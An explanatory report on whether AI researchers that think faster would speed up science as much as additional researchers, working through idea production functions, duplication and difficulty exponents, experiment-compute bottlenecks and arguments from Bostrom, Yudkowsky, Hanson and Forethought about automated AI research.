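# Whether faster AI researchers speed up science as much as additional researchers do

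## Two ways to add research effort

Research effort is the work of finding things out: reading, thinking, writing code, designing experiments and interpreting results. An organisation can increase it by adding researchers or, in principle, by having researchers who work faster. Suppose a laboratory can have either ten researchers who work at ordinary human speed or one who thinks and works ten times as fast, and all eleven are equally able. Both options supply the same amount of thought per day. Would they make the same progress?

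Until recently, hardly anyone had a practical reason to compare faster researchers with additional ones. A company can advertise for nine more engineers, but no salary will get it an engineer who does ten days' thinking in one. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 post on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety researchers), says that AI companies "effectively can't pay more to get faster or much better employees". Organisations in a hurry therefore added people or projects. RAND, the American research institute, had concluded from its studies of US Air Force policy that the most efficient way to develop something new may be to run parallel projects in the early, cheaper stages. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) presented a mathematical model to help decide how many competing projects to run, which the Air Force could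 control, unlike how fast its engineers thought.

Both options are available with AI systems. A trained system is a large file of numbers, so anyone with the file and enough chips can run many copies of it. Training takes far more computing power than running a copy does. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, estimates that a company that has just finished training a system could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies. Developers can also make each copy faster. The report's example is OpenAI's move from the language model GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly brought the same performance at higher speed and lower cost.

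"Number" means how many researchers work at the same time, and "speed" means how many times faster than a human each of them thinks and works.

### Parallel and sequential work

A project that needs a hundred days of thought might consist of a hundred separate one-day jobs, such as checking a hundred datasets for errors. Ten ordinary researchers would finish in ten days, and so would one researcher working ten times as fast. In this kind of parallel work, no job depends on another, so it makes no difference whether the extra effort comes from more researchers or faster ones.

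The same hundred days of work could instead form a chain of ten steps, each needing ten days of thought, where nobody can sensibly start a step before knowing the result of the previous one. Long mathematical proofs and searches for obscure bugs can be like this. The ten ordinary researchers would take a hundred days, because nine of them would have little to do at any given time. The fast researcher would finish in ten days. Adding people does not shorten this kind of work, which is called sequential or serial.

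A fast researcher can do a team's jobs one after another, but a team can't match a fast researcher on work where each step depends on the one before. So for pure thought, and with equal ability, faster researchers should help at least as much as additional ones. How much more they help depends on how much of real research is sequential in this way, and people disagree widely about that. One commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* (2025) described the dispute as "warring intuitions" about a tree of discoveries, which some imagine as deep and narrow and others as wide, with a way around any slow branch for anyone who can pay for the computing.

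*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that routine scientific labour (running assays, screening compounds, analysing data) can be divided well among many AI agents, but that the new ideas connecting one routine phase to the next must come in sequence, because each breakthrough depends on understanding the results of the one before. On this view, the best arrangement is a small team that develops ideas in sequence and directs a very large apparatus to carry out its plans. This argument is about adding agents, however, and faster agents have a different effect. An agent that understands last month's result and has the next idea ten times sooner does shorten the sequence, or at least the part spent thinking.

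Even the parallel part of research is harder to divide up than the datasets in the example. Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, contrasts research with manufacturing in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). A manufacturer who doubles all the labour, machines and land can at least double output by doing the same thing twice. If two research teams do the same work, the second adds almost nothing. Extra researchers help only to the extent that someone can find them different useful things to do and then fit the results together. A commenter on the slow-corporations post had the same worry about AI, that a thousand research groups working in parallel might reach the same twenty insights fifty times over. Members of a larger community also have more to keep up with, and in the mathematical model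 in *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026), they have to stop more often to absorb what the others have found.

A single fast researcher avoids most of this because she knows what she has already tried, but she has no colleague who sees the problem differently. Ten people have different educations and prejudices, which gives them an advantage over one faster person. That advantage may be smaller for AI, at least for now, because copies of one system tend to share their biases. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together might have advanced quantum mechanics sooner than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. He also expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, because artificial networks are much easier to alter than brains.

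### Experiments and people in the loop

The example so far has involved only thinking, but another of Trammell's examples also involves implementation and testing. The managers of a robot factory want to build each robot in less time or for less money. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to identify an improvement, implement it and test it, probably several times, before the factory produced robots any faster. Engineers who thought ten times as fast would identify improvements sooner, but they would speed up the tests much less, because the tests run at the pace of the production line.

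In AI research, a stock of chips plays the part of the production line. Researchers commonly test an idea by training a model with it and measuring the model's performance, and the computing power they use for these tests is called experiment compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes it from the computing power used to run the AI researchers themselves and to train their successors. The three are easy to confuse because they are often all called "compute", but chips that are running extra AI researchers are not available for experiments at the same time.

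An AI researcher who works ten times as fast therefore still has to wait. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) draws on interviews in March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. Most said the time experiments take to run was the main limit on how much abundant AI labour could speed up their field, and one said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips. The sample is small and came from the interviewers' own contacts, but the researcher who described the backlog had seen it at work and was not making a prediction.

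If a ten-day experiment follows each of the ten steps in the chain, the ordinary team now needs two hundred days and the fast researcher needs a hundred and ten, of which she spends a hundred waiting. She still finishes well ahead of the team, but working ten times as fast cuts the total time by less than half. The amount of waiting will vary by field. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), mathematics, computer science and computational biology would gain most from abundant AI thought, while fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development, would gain less.

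People slow the work down in a similar way. AI systems already write most of the code at the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). But they cannot yet do everything a researcher does, and whenever the work comes back to a person, it proceeds at a person's pace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that human beings are hard to speed up. To illustrate a century of technology squeezed into a decade, it imagines technology advancing at its historical pace while everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

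This is why so much of the discussion concerns full automation of AI research, when AI systems can do every task of AI researchers and engineers at least as well as people. Forethought describes such systems as able to stand in for any remote research worker at the companies advancing the state of the art. Until then, a laboratory that makes its AI systems ten times faster speeds up only part of its workforce. Once research is fully automated, the laboratory can make its entire workforce ten times larger or ten times faster, so the opening question applies to the whole workforce.

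### Quality as a separate matter

AI systems may also become *better* researchers, with sounder judgement about which problems to attack and more ability to solve them. This gain in quality is distinct from a gain in number or speed. Chan and colleagues expect automation to bring all three, yielding a workforce that is "larger, smarter, and faster". The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated them in his book *Superintelligence*. As the reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises the chapter, a speed superintelligence could do what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is especially good at tasks that break into parts. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that are beyond humans in practice, without necessarily being faster.

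Standard models of research combine the quality and number of researchers into a single measure of effort, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If effort added up this way, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli reasonably finds this implausible.

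Speed and quality are hard to separate in practice. Forethought notes that recent "reasoning" models give much better answers when they have more computing power to think for longer, so an AI system that thinks ten times as fast can use that speed to think ten times as much about each answer, and seem cleverer rather than faster. Any comparison of number with speed therefore has to decide how to treat quality. The rest of this report holds it fixed except where noted.

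The slow-corporations post is unusual in giving each of these quantities a line of its own. It compares three imaginary AI companies:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | The median at a leading AI company | Roughly what a leading AI company would have after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |
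| Total chip time, in years of one Nvidia H100 chip | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

The first line is another way of stating speed, since staff who think fifty times as fast do fifty years of work in one calendar year. Their chips run no faster, so the post tells readers to ignore any advantage AutomatedCorp might seem to have from being able to run a single training job for years. The post argues that anyone who expects SlowCorp to do much worse than NormalCorp should also expect AutomatedCorp to do much better than NormalCorp. But the number, speed and quality of staff all change from one column to the next, so a reader who agrees learns little about which of the three is responsible.

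Chan and colleagues use a shorter version of the same thought experiment when they argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's human researchers were "ten times fewer or slower". That seems right, but it leaves open whether losing researchers would be as bad as slowing them down. A commenter on the slow-corporations post objected that placing SlowCorp in today's conditions exaggerates how badly it would do, because current research practice developed around the current ratio of people to chips. A world that had always had so little labour would have put far more into automating its experiments, and its large training runs would finish in a day.

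### How forecasters count AI labour

The answer matters because most models of AI-driven acceleration count AI labour as extra researchers. Trammell calls growth in the number of researchers the primary channel in most models of self-improving AI to date. Forethought's report on the software intelligence explosion notes that its count of AI researchers assumes efficiency gains go towards running more copies, not faster ones. Modellers who do include speed may simply multiply it by the number of researchers. Forethought's interviewers, for example, asked about a company with thirty copies of each employee, each thinking thirty times as fast, and entered this as 900 times the labour. This method gives the same figure for 900 copies at human speed and for one copy at 900 times human speed, though the single copy would finish a long chain of reasoning far sooner.

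## How growth models turn researcher numbers into progress

A company with 900 times the labour will not necessarily make progress 900 times as fast. To estimate progress from labour, forecasters use an equation from growth economics called the idea production function. It gives the rate of technological progress based on the amount of research under way and the technology already reached. Economists developed it to explain why income per person in rich countries keeps rising. They had human researchers in mind, who all think at roughly the same speed, so the equation includes the number of researchers but not their speed.

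The technology level, A, is a single number. For a whole economy it usually stands for productivity, or how much people can produce with given labour and machinery. For AI it can stand for the efficiency of the software. The expression dA/dt is the amount A rises per year, and dividing it by A gives the growth rate, a percentage per year. If A goes from 100 to 102 in one year and from 200 to 202 in a later year, it rises by 2 both times, but the growth rate falls from 2% to 1%. Some of the argument about whether research is getting harder depends on whether people mean the amount or the percentage.

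### Romer's equation

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, made progress proportional both to research effort and to existing knowledge:

dA/dt = δ · H · A

Here δ is a constant for how productive research is, and H is the "human capital" in research, which Romer measured in years of education and training rather than number of people. Models of AI research generally replace H with the number of researchers, L.

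Existing knowledge appears on the right-hand side of the equation because any number of people can use a design at once, which is not true of a machine or a person's skill. In one of Romer's examples, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering on a disk drive that holds 20 megabytes, then builds a factory where a hundred workers make 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another hundred workers, but it can reuse the design. If it also doubled the engineering to 20,000 hours and got a 30-megabyte drive, doubling every input would triple the total storage produced.

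Researchers gain from old designs too. An inventor can study the patent on someone else's product and learn something that helps her design her own, even though the patent bars her from making that product. Romer assumed that everyone in research can draw on the whole stock of knowledge, so an engineer today gets more done than an equally educated engineer did a hundred years ago.

Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δ · H, or δ · L with researchers counted by number. If 10,000 researchers produce growth of 2% a year, 20,000 produce 4% a year for as long as their number stays at 20,000. This very strong claim depends on progress being exactly proportional to knowledge. Romer acknowledged this, calling unbounded growth "more like an assumption than a result of the model". If each doubling of knowledge made researchers less than twice as productive, growth would slow down. He wrote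 that this kind of theory could not settle whether research opportunities were running out. He chose proportionality because it kept the algebra simple and because he saw no sign in recent history that opportunities were running out.

### Jones's objection

Charles Jones (1995) pointed out in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* that the number of scientists and engineers in research had grown exponentially for decades, but economic growth had not sped up. He imagined an economist in 1929 who fits a straight line to the logarithm of US income per person since 1880 and extends it to 1987. The forecast is only about 5% too high. Growth averaged 1.81% a year before 1929 and 1.75% a year from then to 1987.

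*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum 1997) reports that the number of scientists and engineers doing research for American companies grew by nearly 5% a year between 1953 and 1993, so there were about four times as many in the last decade of that period as in the first. Under Romer's equation, productivity growth in manufacturing should also have quadrupled, from 1.6% a year to more than 6%. But the paper reports growth of 1.6% a year in the first decade, then 1.8%, 0.4% and 1.3% in the next three.

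Growth rates are noisy, so an increase could have gone unnoticed. Jones's 95% confidence interval for the change in US growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–87 runs from a fall of 1.69 percentage points to a rise of 1.88. The data are therefore compatible with a doubling of growth, but hardly with a fourfold rise. Measuring human capital instead of headcount doesn't make the equation fit either, because the average American adult's schooling also rose, from 9.3 years in 1950 to 12.6 in 1986.

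Young (1995), in *Growth Without Scale Effects*, suggested that the mismatch could also arise because a larger market supports more kinds of product, each of which needs its own research. One of his examples is contraceptives. If there are ten types instead of one, it may take ten teams to keep them all improving as fast as the single type once did. Growth then stays the same while the number of researchers rises, even if research on each product is as productive as ever.

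### The revised equation

Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, modified Romer's model to fit the evidence. Its central equation, in the notation that Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, and Tadepalli both use for AI research, is:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Economics papers often write φ for the exponent on A, so φ equals 1 − β. Setting λ to 1 and β to 0 gives Romer's equation.

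The duplication exponent, λ, sets how strongly progress responds to more researchers working at once. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. At λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the rate by only 41%, and doubling the rate takes four times as many researchers. Economists call this diminishing return the "stepping on toes" effect. It arises partly because coordination takes time and partly because researchers duplicate each other's work, sometimes knowingly, as when companies race for the same patent. If laboratories hire the best applicants first, later recruits will also be less able and add less to progress, though this would not apply to identical copies of an AI system.

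The exponent λ applies only to the number of people working at the same time. At λ = 0.5, four researchers working for one year contribute two units of effective effort (the square root of four), while one researcher working for four years contributes four units. The model gives a year of one person's work the same value whenever it happens, and discounts it only when others are working at the same time.

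The difficulty exponent, β, sets how quickly further progress gets harder as technology advances. Earlier discoveries supply tools and ideas for later ones, which is the effect Romer had in mind, but they also use up the easiest ideas, which Ord calls the "fishing-out effect". AI research has already used up some of its easy gains. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicated text from training data and better balancing a model's size with the amount of data it learns from.

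Dividing the equation by A makes β easier to interpret:

growth rate = δ · L^λ / A^β

If β is 0, a constant number of researchers can keep technology growing by the same percentage every year indefinitely. If β is 1, they add the same amount every year, so the percentage growth rate falls. If β is 2, each time technology doubles, the same researchers add half as much per year as before, and the growth rate falls to a quarter of its previous value.

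### Long-run growth

When β is above 0, growth can continue only if the number of researchers keeps rising to make up for the increasing difficulty.

Suppose researcher numbers grow at a steady rate g_L. The top of the fraction, L^λ, then grows at λ · g_L a year. If technology grows at a rate g, the bottom, A^β, grows at β · g. The fraction as a whole, and therefore the growth rate of technology, stays constant only if top and bottom grow equally fast, so λ · g_L = β · g. Rearranging gives:

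g = λ · g_L / β

When technology grows faster than this rate, difficulty rises faster than research effort and growth slows down. The reverse happens when it grows more slowly, so technological growth tends towards this rate over time. With λ = 0.5 and β = 2, for example, researcher numbers that grow at 4% a year sustain technological growth of 1% a year.

The formula includes the growth rate of the number of researchers, not the number itself. This departs greatly from Romer, and it led Jones to conclude that long-run growth depends on things economists usually take as given, above all population growth. Countries can also move people into research from other jobs. Jones (2002) reports in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* that the share of American workers in research tripled between 1950 and 1993. While such a shift lasts, it raises g_L just as a growing population does,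 but it must eventually end because the share cannot exceed 100%. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the current growth of global research effort at less than 5% a year. With the same exponents, that would support technological growth of at most 1.25% a year.

Suppose the number of researchers doubles overnight, then continues to grow at 4% a year. With λ at 0.5, the growth rate of technology jumps from 1% to 1.41%. But faster progress makes the remaining ideas harder sooner, so growth sinks back towards 1%. The level of technology ends up permanently higher than it would otherwise have been, by a factor of 2^(λ/β), or about 19% with these exponents. The doubling brings every later technology forward by up to seventeen or eighteen years, the time the workforce would have taken to double by itself.

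In *Growth*, a review of models in which ideas drive growth, Jones (1998) finds this split across the field. A larger population raises the long-run growth rate in some models and only the level of income in others. But the practical difference can take a long time to appear. In the example above, growth is still about 1.17% thirty-five years after the doubling. Anyone forecasting a decade ahead would be wrong to treat the extra growth as negligible just because economists call it temporary.

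### A worked example

In the simplest case, the number of researchers is constant. Groth, Koch and Steger (2006), in *Rethinking the Concept of Long-Run Economic Growth*, use the Jones model without population growth to argue that economists need a broader notion of regular growth than exponential growth. In this case, technology never stops improving, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

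To find its path, multiply both sides of Jones's equation by A^(β−1). The right-hand side is then just δ · L^λ, which is constant, and the left-hand side is the rate at which A^β/β rises. So A^β goes up in a straight line:

A^β = A₀^β + β · δ · L^λ · t

where A₀ is the starting level and t is the time in years. (If the number of researchers varies, Tadepalli's more general solution replaces L^λ · t with the sum of L^λ over the period.)

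If technology (A) starts at 1 and initially grows 2% a year, with β = 2 and λ = 0.5, then δ · L^λ must equal 0.02 because A is 1 at the start. The formula becomes A² = 1 + 0.04t. Technology doubles when A² reaches 4, which takes 75 years. At a constant 2% a year, it would take 35.

Doubling the number of researchers multiplies δ · L^λ by √2, so A² = 1 + 0.0566t and technology doubles in about 53 years. The larger workforce reaches any given level of technology in 71% of the time the smaller one needs. Halving the time would require four times as many researchers.

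| | Original number of researchers | Twice as many |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate at the start | 2% | 2.83% |
| Years until technology doubles | 75 | 53 |
| Technology level after 75 years | 2 | 2.29 |
| Growth rate after 75 years | 0.50% | 0.54% |

After 75 years, one workforce is twice the size of the other, but both are improving the technology at almost the same percentage rate. The larger one faces harder problems because it has already solved the ones the smaller workforce is still working on. Progress slows severely for both. The original researchers take 75 years to double the level of technology and another 300 to double it again. An exponent of β = 2 means that research gets harder very fast, so these results depend heavily on the actual exponent.

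### Evidence that ideas get harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known attempt to measure the slowdown. Its method is modelled on the way economists split economic growth into the contributions of labour, machinery and technology. Bloom and colleagues write growth as the number of researchers multiplied by "research productivity", the percentage growth that each researcher produces. Research productivity is therefore measured growth divided by the number of researchers, and under Romer's equation it should stay constant.

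Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell sharply in the industries, products and firms they examined. Their most striking case is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Maintaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues put β at about 3.1, assuming λ is 1. Kortum's figures for manufacturing give a similar value. If researcher numbers grow at nearly 5% a year and productivity at 1.2%, the long-run formula makes β about 4 when λ is 1.

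The same reasoning gives a very different exponent for chips. If density doubled about every two years, it rose roughly a millionfold over forty years. Because the growth rate stayed constant, A^β must have risen by the same factor as the number of researchers, which was 18. That makes β only about 0.2.

As Tadepalli notes, the technology level has no natural units, and β depends on the units chosen, so it would be a mistake to conclude that research on chips is fifteen times easier than research in general. Density counts components per area. An engineer who measured progress by the number of components along one edge of a chip would be taking the square root of density, and would get a β of 0.4 from the same history. An estimate of β is therefore useful only together with its measure of technology, and the 3.1 for economic productivity should not be carried over to the efficiency of AI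 software.

The main dispute about the study is over how it measures research productivity. *Equitable Growth's Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, accepts that ideas are getting harder to find if a given number of researchers is expected to deliver a constant percentage of growth, but questions that benchmark. In absolute terms, chip research has become far more productive. Density rose a millionfold while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each researcher now adds more than 50,000 times as many components per chip as one did in the early 1970s. The objection has less force for the whole economy, because with β above 1 each researcher adds less even in absolute terms. Forecasters can largely ignore the choice of benchmark, because the equation allows for either and a forecast depends on how many researchers it took to get from one level to the next.

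Young's explanation is a more serious rival because it concerns what is happening to research itself. If the extra researchers had only spread out over more products, research on each product would be as productive as before. But sustaining Moore's Law, a single line of improvement, took ever more researchers, so the spread across products can't explain all of the decline in research productivity. It may still explain part of the decline in the economy-wide figures, in which case 3.1 overstates how quickly any one line of research gets harder.

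The assumption that λ is 1 adds further uncertainty. Research productivity can fall because the remaining ideas are harder to find or because more researchers duplicate more work, and the two causes can't be distinguished from the growth record. If λ were 0.5, duplication would explain half of the measured decline (in logarithms), and the same data would give a β of about 1.55 instead of 3.1. The ratio λ/β, which is the returns to research, r, would still be roughly 0.32, so each doubling of cumulative research effort would produce about a third of a doubling in technology.

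Long-run growth depends on λ and β only through their ratio, λ/β, but over shorter periods λ also matters by itself. For example, an economy with λ = 1 and β = 3.1 could have the same history as one with λ = 0.5 and β = 1.55. If both suddenly had ten times as many researchers, progress would at first speed up tenfold in the first economy and about threefold in the second.

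## What the same equation says about faster researchers

Suppose the researchers in both of those economies had become ten times as fast instead of ten times as numerous. If everything else in research also ran ten times as fast, progress would speed up tenfold in both. λ would make no difference, because there would be no extra people to get in each other's way.

Jones's equation has no term for speed, but a few lines of algebra can add one. The derivation below and the figures calculated from it are original to this report, though the intuition behind the derivation is much older.

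### Playing history faster

Imagine a film of a century of research, played at ten times the normal speed. The same people have the same ideas in the same order, race each other for the same patents and waste the same months on experiments that a rival has already tried. The century takes ten years to watch, so at every point technology improves ten times as fast for the viewer as it did for the researchers.

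Call the time on the laboratory wall τ and the time in the cinema t. By their own clock these are ordinary researchers, so the ordinary equation applies:

dA/dτ = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

If they work s times as fast as other people, they live through s years of their own time in each calendar year. Their progress per calendar year is therefore s times as large:

dA/dt = s · δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Speed has an exponent of 1, while the number of researchers has an exponent of λ. Doubling the speed therefore doubles the rate of progress, whatever the value of λ.

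The original equation already implied something like this, because it discounts only work that people do at the same time. A researcher who is four times as fast does four years of one person's work in one year.

The derivation assumes that everything involved in research speeds up by the same factor, including experiments, equipment deliveries and letters from colleagues abroad. No real laboratory could speed up all of these equally, so the exponent on speed is at best 1.

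In the example where technology takes 75 years to double, λ is 0.5, β is 2, and technology follows A² = 1 + 0.04t. If the same researchers work twice as fast, technology follows A² = 1 + 0.08t and doubles in 37.5 years.

| | Original researchers | Twice as many | Twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate at the start | 2% | 2.83% | 4% |
| Years until technology doubles | 75 | 53 | 37.5 |
| Technology level after 75 years | 2 | 2.29 | 2.65 |
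| Growth rate after 75 years | 0.50% | 0.54% | 0.57% |

### Converting speed into numbers

A workforce n times as large makes progress n^λ times as fast, and one that works s times as fast makes progress s times as fast. The two are equal when n = s^(1/λ). The table shows how much larger a workforce would have to be to match a tenfold speed-up, and what speed-up would match ten times as many researchers.

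| λ | Researchers needed to match a tenfold speed-up | Speed-up that ten times the researchers would match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times as many | 10 |
| 0.7 | 27 times as many | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 100 times as many | 3.2 |
| 0.4 | 316 times as many | 2.5 |

In the first row, speed and number are interchangeable. *Why AI may not foom*, a forum post about AI systems that improve themselves, uses this case as an approximation. According to the post, a system should find upgrades twice as fast if its hardware is twice as fast, or if it has twice as much hardware and can divide the search perfectly.

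Further down the table, small differences in λ lead to large differences in the estimates. Two forecasters who put λ at 0.5 and 0.4 hardly differ over what a laboratory would gain by doubling its staff (41% against 32%). But they differ by a factor of three over how many researchers a tenfold speed-up is worth, and by a factor of ten for a hundredfold speed-up, which is worth 10,000 times as many researchers if λ is 0.5 and 100,000 times as many if it is 0.4.

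Forethought's interviewers multiplied speed by number to get 900 times the labour from thirty copies of each employee at thirty times human speed. The conversion shows that the same product can give very different rates of progress. With λ at 0.5 and all of research sped up, that workforce would make progress about 164 times as fast as the original one. The figure would be 30 with 900 copies of each employee at human speed, and 900 with one copy of each at 900 times human speed. None of these is a forecast for AI research, because Forethought's interviewees did not expect experiments to speed up along with the staff.

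Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives extreme examples of faster thinking and of more thinkers. A mind that ran a million times as fast as a human brain could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Bostrom also imagines MegaEarth, a planet with a million times Earth's population but no better means of communication. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 of them would be alive there at once. Bostrom expects new ideas to arrive there "at a furious pace", but doesn't estimate how fast.

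If λ is 0.5, MegaEarth would make a thousand years of Earth's progress in one year. An Earth where everything ran a million times as fast would make the same progress in less than nine hours. Nobody has measured λ over anything like this range, so the comparison only illustrates how much can depend on λ.

### Difficulty and long-run growth

Working faster does not make ideas easier to find. The difficulty exponent, β, stays the same, and in the 75-year example the fast researchers' growth rate falls from 4% to 0.57%, barely above that of the original workforce. They still need 75 years of their own working time to double the level of technology and another 300 to double it again, or 37.5 and 150 calendar years.

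If the number of researchers is growing, it matters which clock the growth follows. The film speeds up births, schooling and hiring along with everything else. Played at ten times the speed, a workforce that grew by 4% a year grows by 40%, and the long-run growth of technology rises tenfold as well. But researchers might think faster while their number still grew by 4% per calendar year. Then:

growth rate = s · δ · L^λ / A^β

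A constant s does not grow, so the long-run growth rate of technology is still λ · g_L / β, or 1% a year with the same exponents.

Doubling researchers' speed would at first raise growth from 1% to 2%, but growth would then fall back towards 1% as the problems got harder. The level of technology would end up permanently 41% higher (a factor of 2^(1/β)), compared with 19% for doubling the number of researchers. Later technologies would eventually arrive about 35 years sooner, compared with 17 or 18 years sooner if the number of researchers doubled. Even a tenfold speed-up, which would bring technologies forward by about 115 years, would leave long-run growth at 1%. Growth would rise permanently only if researchers kept getting faster, which might happen if progress in AI sped up the AI researchers themselves.

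This may help to make sense of an odd-looking claim by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, describes an economy run by "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains. Ems typically think about a thousand times as fast as humans, and their economy doubles every few weeks. Yet Hanson considers it a myth that their speed explains this growth, writing that the greater speed of ems "should not much increase growth".

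Hanson attributes the fast growth instead to stronger competition, the greater importance of computers and, especially, factories' ability to make workers as quickly as they make other equipment. The last of these raises g_L in the long-run formula, which speed alone doesn't do. The formula only partly matches his account, because he expects most em growth to come from adding workers and machines, and innovation to matter less than it does today. He also assumes that the hardware for an em costs roughly in proportion to its speed, so one em sped up a thousandfold costs about as much as a thousand ems at human speed and yields the same amount of thought. Under the equation, the fast em would still contribute more to research if λ were below 1.

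### Taking turns

A different argument, from computing, reaches a weaker conclusion but doesn't depend on the whole world speeding up. A processor ten times as fast as an ordinary one can run ten programs by repeatedly giving each a short turn, and all ten will finish about as soon as they would on ten ordinary processors. But ten ordinary processors can't speed up a single program in which every instruction depends on the result of the one before.

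A researcher who is ten times as fast could do whatever ten ordinary researchers can do, and by the same time. She would divide her day in the same way, spending a tenth of it on each one's work. If two of them would have needed to compare notes at noon, she would switch between their jobs more often, so that both had reached the right stage by then.

Making researchers faster can shorten a project more than adding researchers can. Suppose a project needs a hundred days of thought, and its serial depth, the length of the longest chain of steps that must be done in order, is twenty days. Ten ordinary researchers need at least twenty days, and so do a thousand, but one researcher who is ten times as fast needs only ten. A team of researchers that fast could finish in as little as two days, because each step in the chain would take a tenth of the time.

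The turn-taking argument shows that multiplying the number of researchers can't speed up science more than multiplying their speed by the same factor. So if speed has an exponent of 1, λ can be at most 1. The argument doesn't establish how far below 1 λ is, which depends on how much of the work consists of long chains of steps done in order and how well people can divide up the rest.

It also relies on two assumptions that are more plausible for processors than for people. The first is that switching between jobs takes no time, but people lose time when they return to a job they had put aside. The second is that one worker can do every job, so the fast researcher would need the knowledge of ten specialists. She could study ten subjects in the time her colleagues took to study one each, but she might not remember them all. An AI system that had already learned all ten subjects in training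 would have less of this problem.

The other assumption is that one viewpoint is as good as ten. *Superintelligence 5* concludes that a fast mind should be able to do anything a comparable group can. It considers one exception, the variety of people in a group, and replies that a single fast system could use different approaches at different times. That may be hard for a person, who can't easily set aside what she already believes. A computer could run ten different AI models in turn, but they would be ten researchers sharing a fast machine, not one fast researcher.

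Bostrom is more cautious and thinks there may be no definite ranking of fast minds and large groups. Other things being equal, he expects groups to do better on work that splits into parts and on work that needs "the combination of many different perspectives and skill sets". If the benefit of different perspectives were large enough to outweigh the duplication, λ would be above 1, and ten researchers would achieve more than one who was ten times as fast.

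A 1999 chess match gives some idea of how well many people can combine their viewpoints. Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a World Team of more than 50,000 people, counting everyone who took part at least once. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, another master advised it, and about 5,000 people voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its strongest members could have played alone, but Kasparov won after four months. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) takes the result as a sign of how much people lose when they can share their thinking only through speech. The match is poor evidence about speed, because Kasparov's advantage was skill. Yudkowsky also later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions during the game.

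### Yudkowsky's case for sequence

The same paper contains one of the earliest detailed arguments that research depends more on sequence than on headcount. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that what separates the eleventh century from the twenty-first is time, meaning the opportunity for events to happen one after another. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, and the inventors of the transistor had to learn about electricity from people who had already discovered it. He suggests "serial causal depth" as a more descriptive name for this resource.

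Neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second can involve at most about a hundred steps in sequence, however many billions of neurons take part. An ordinary computer processor in 2013 could do about a hundred trillion operations in sequence in a day. If humans had talked without a break for 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, they would have made about one trillion remarks. A single multiplication is far simpler than a remark, so we can't use these figures to estimate how fast an AI researcher could think. But they do suggest that the pace of human thought comes from the speed of neurons rather than from a general limit on thought.

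Yudkowsky cites Intel as evidence that research itself is sequential. Intel spent only about 17% of its sales on research, yet it had not doubled its research staff to bring out new generations of chips twice as fast. He infers that Intel expected most of its future gains to come from discoveries that could be made only after the current ones. But a λ of 0.5 would be enough to explain Intel's choice, since doubling the staff would then speed up progress by only 41%, which might not be worth the money. Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, suggested that Intel might instead have been waiting for people elsewhere to make discoveries.

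The other evidence is the record of science as a whole. Yudkowsky sees no more change between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, despite the vast increase in the number of scientists. To him, "an extra decade seems much more valuable than adding warm bodies". He admits that he is judging most fields from a great distance. Jones makes a similar observation, but neither can separate duplicated work from harder problems, which Yudkowsky also considers as an explanation.

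His preferred explanation was mainly the institutions of science, with their bureaucracy, misdirected funding and attention limited to a few leading figures. He doubted that the same problems would affect a single AI system that expanded onto more hardware. If he was right, λ should be higher for AI systems than for people, and the advantage of speed over number should be smaller. He also did not expect faster hardware to be an important continuing source of AI progress. He thought better algorithms would matter more, partly because they could reduce the number of sequential steps a thought requires.

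### When only the thinking runs faster

The film sped up the entire world, whereas AI developers could at most speed up the researchers. In the chain of ten steps, each followed by a ten-day experiment, thinking ten times as fast cut the total from 200 days to 110. Progress was therefore 1.8 times as fast, which corresponds to an exponent on speed of about 0.26 instead of 1.

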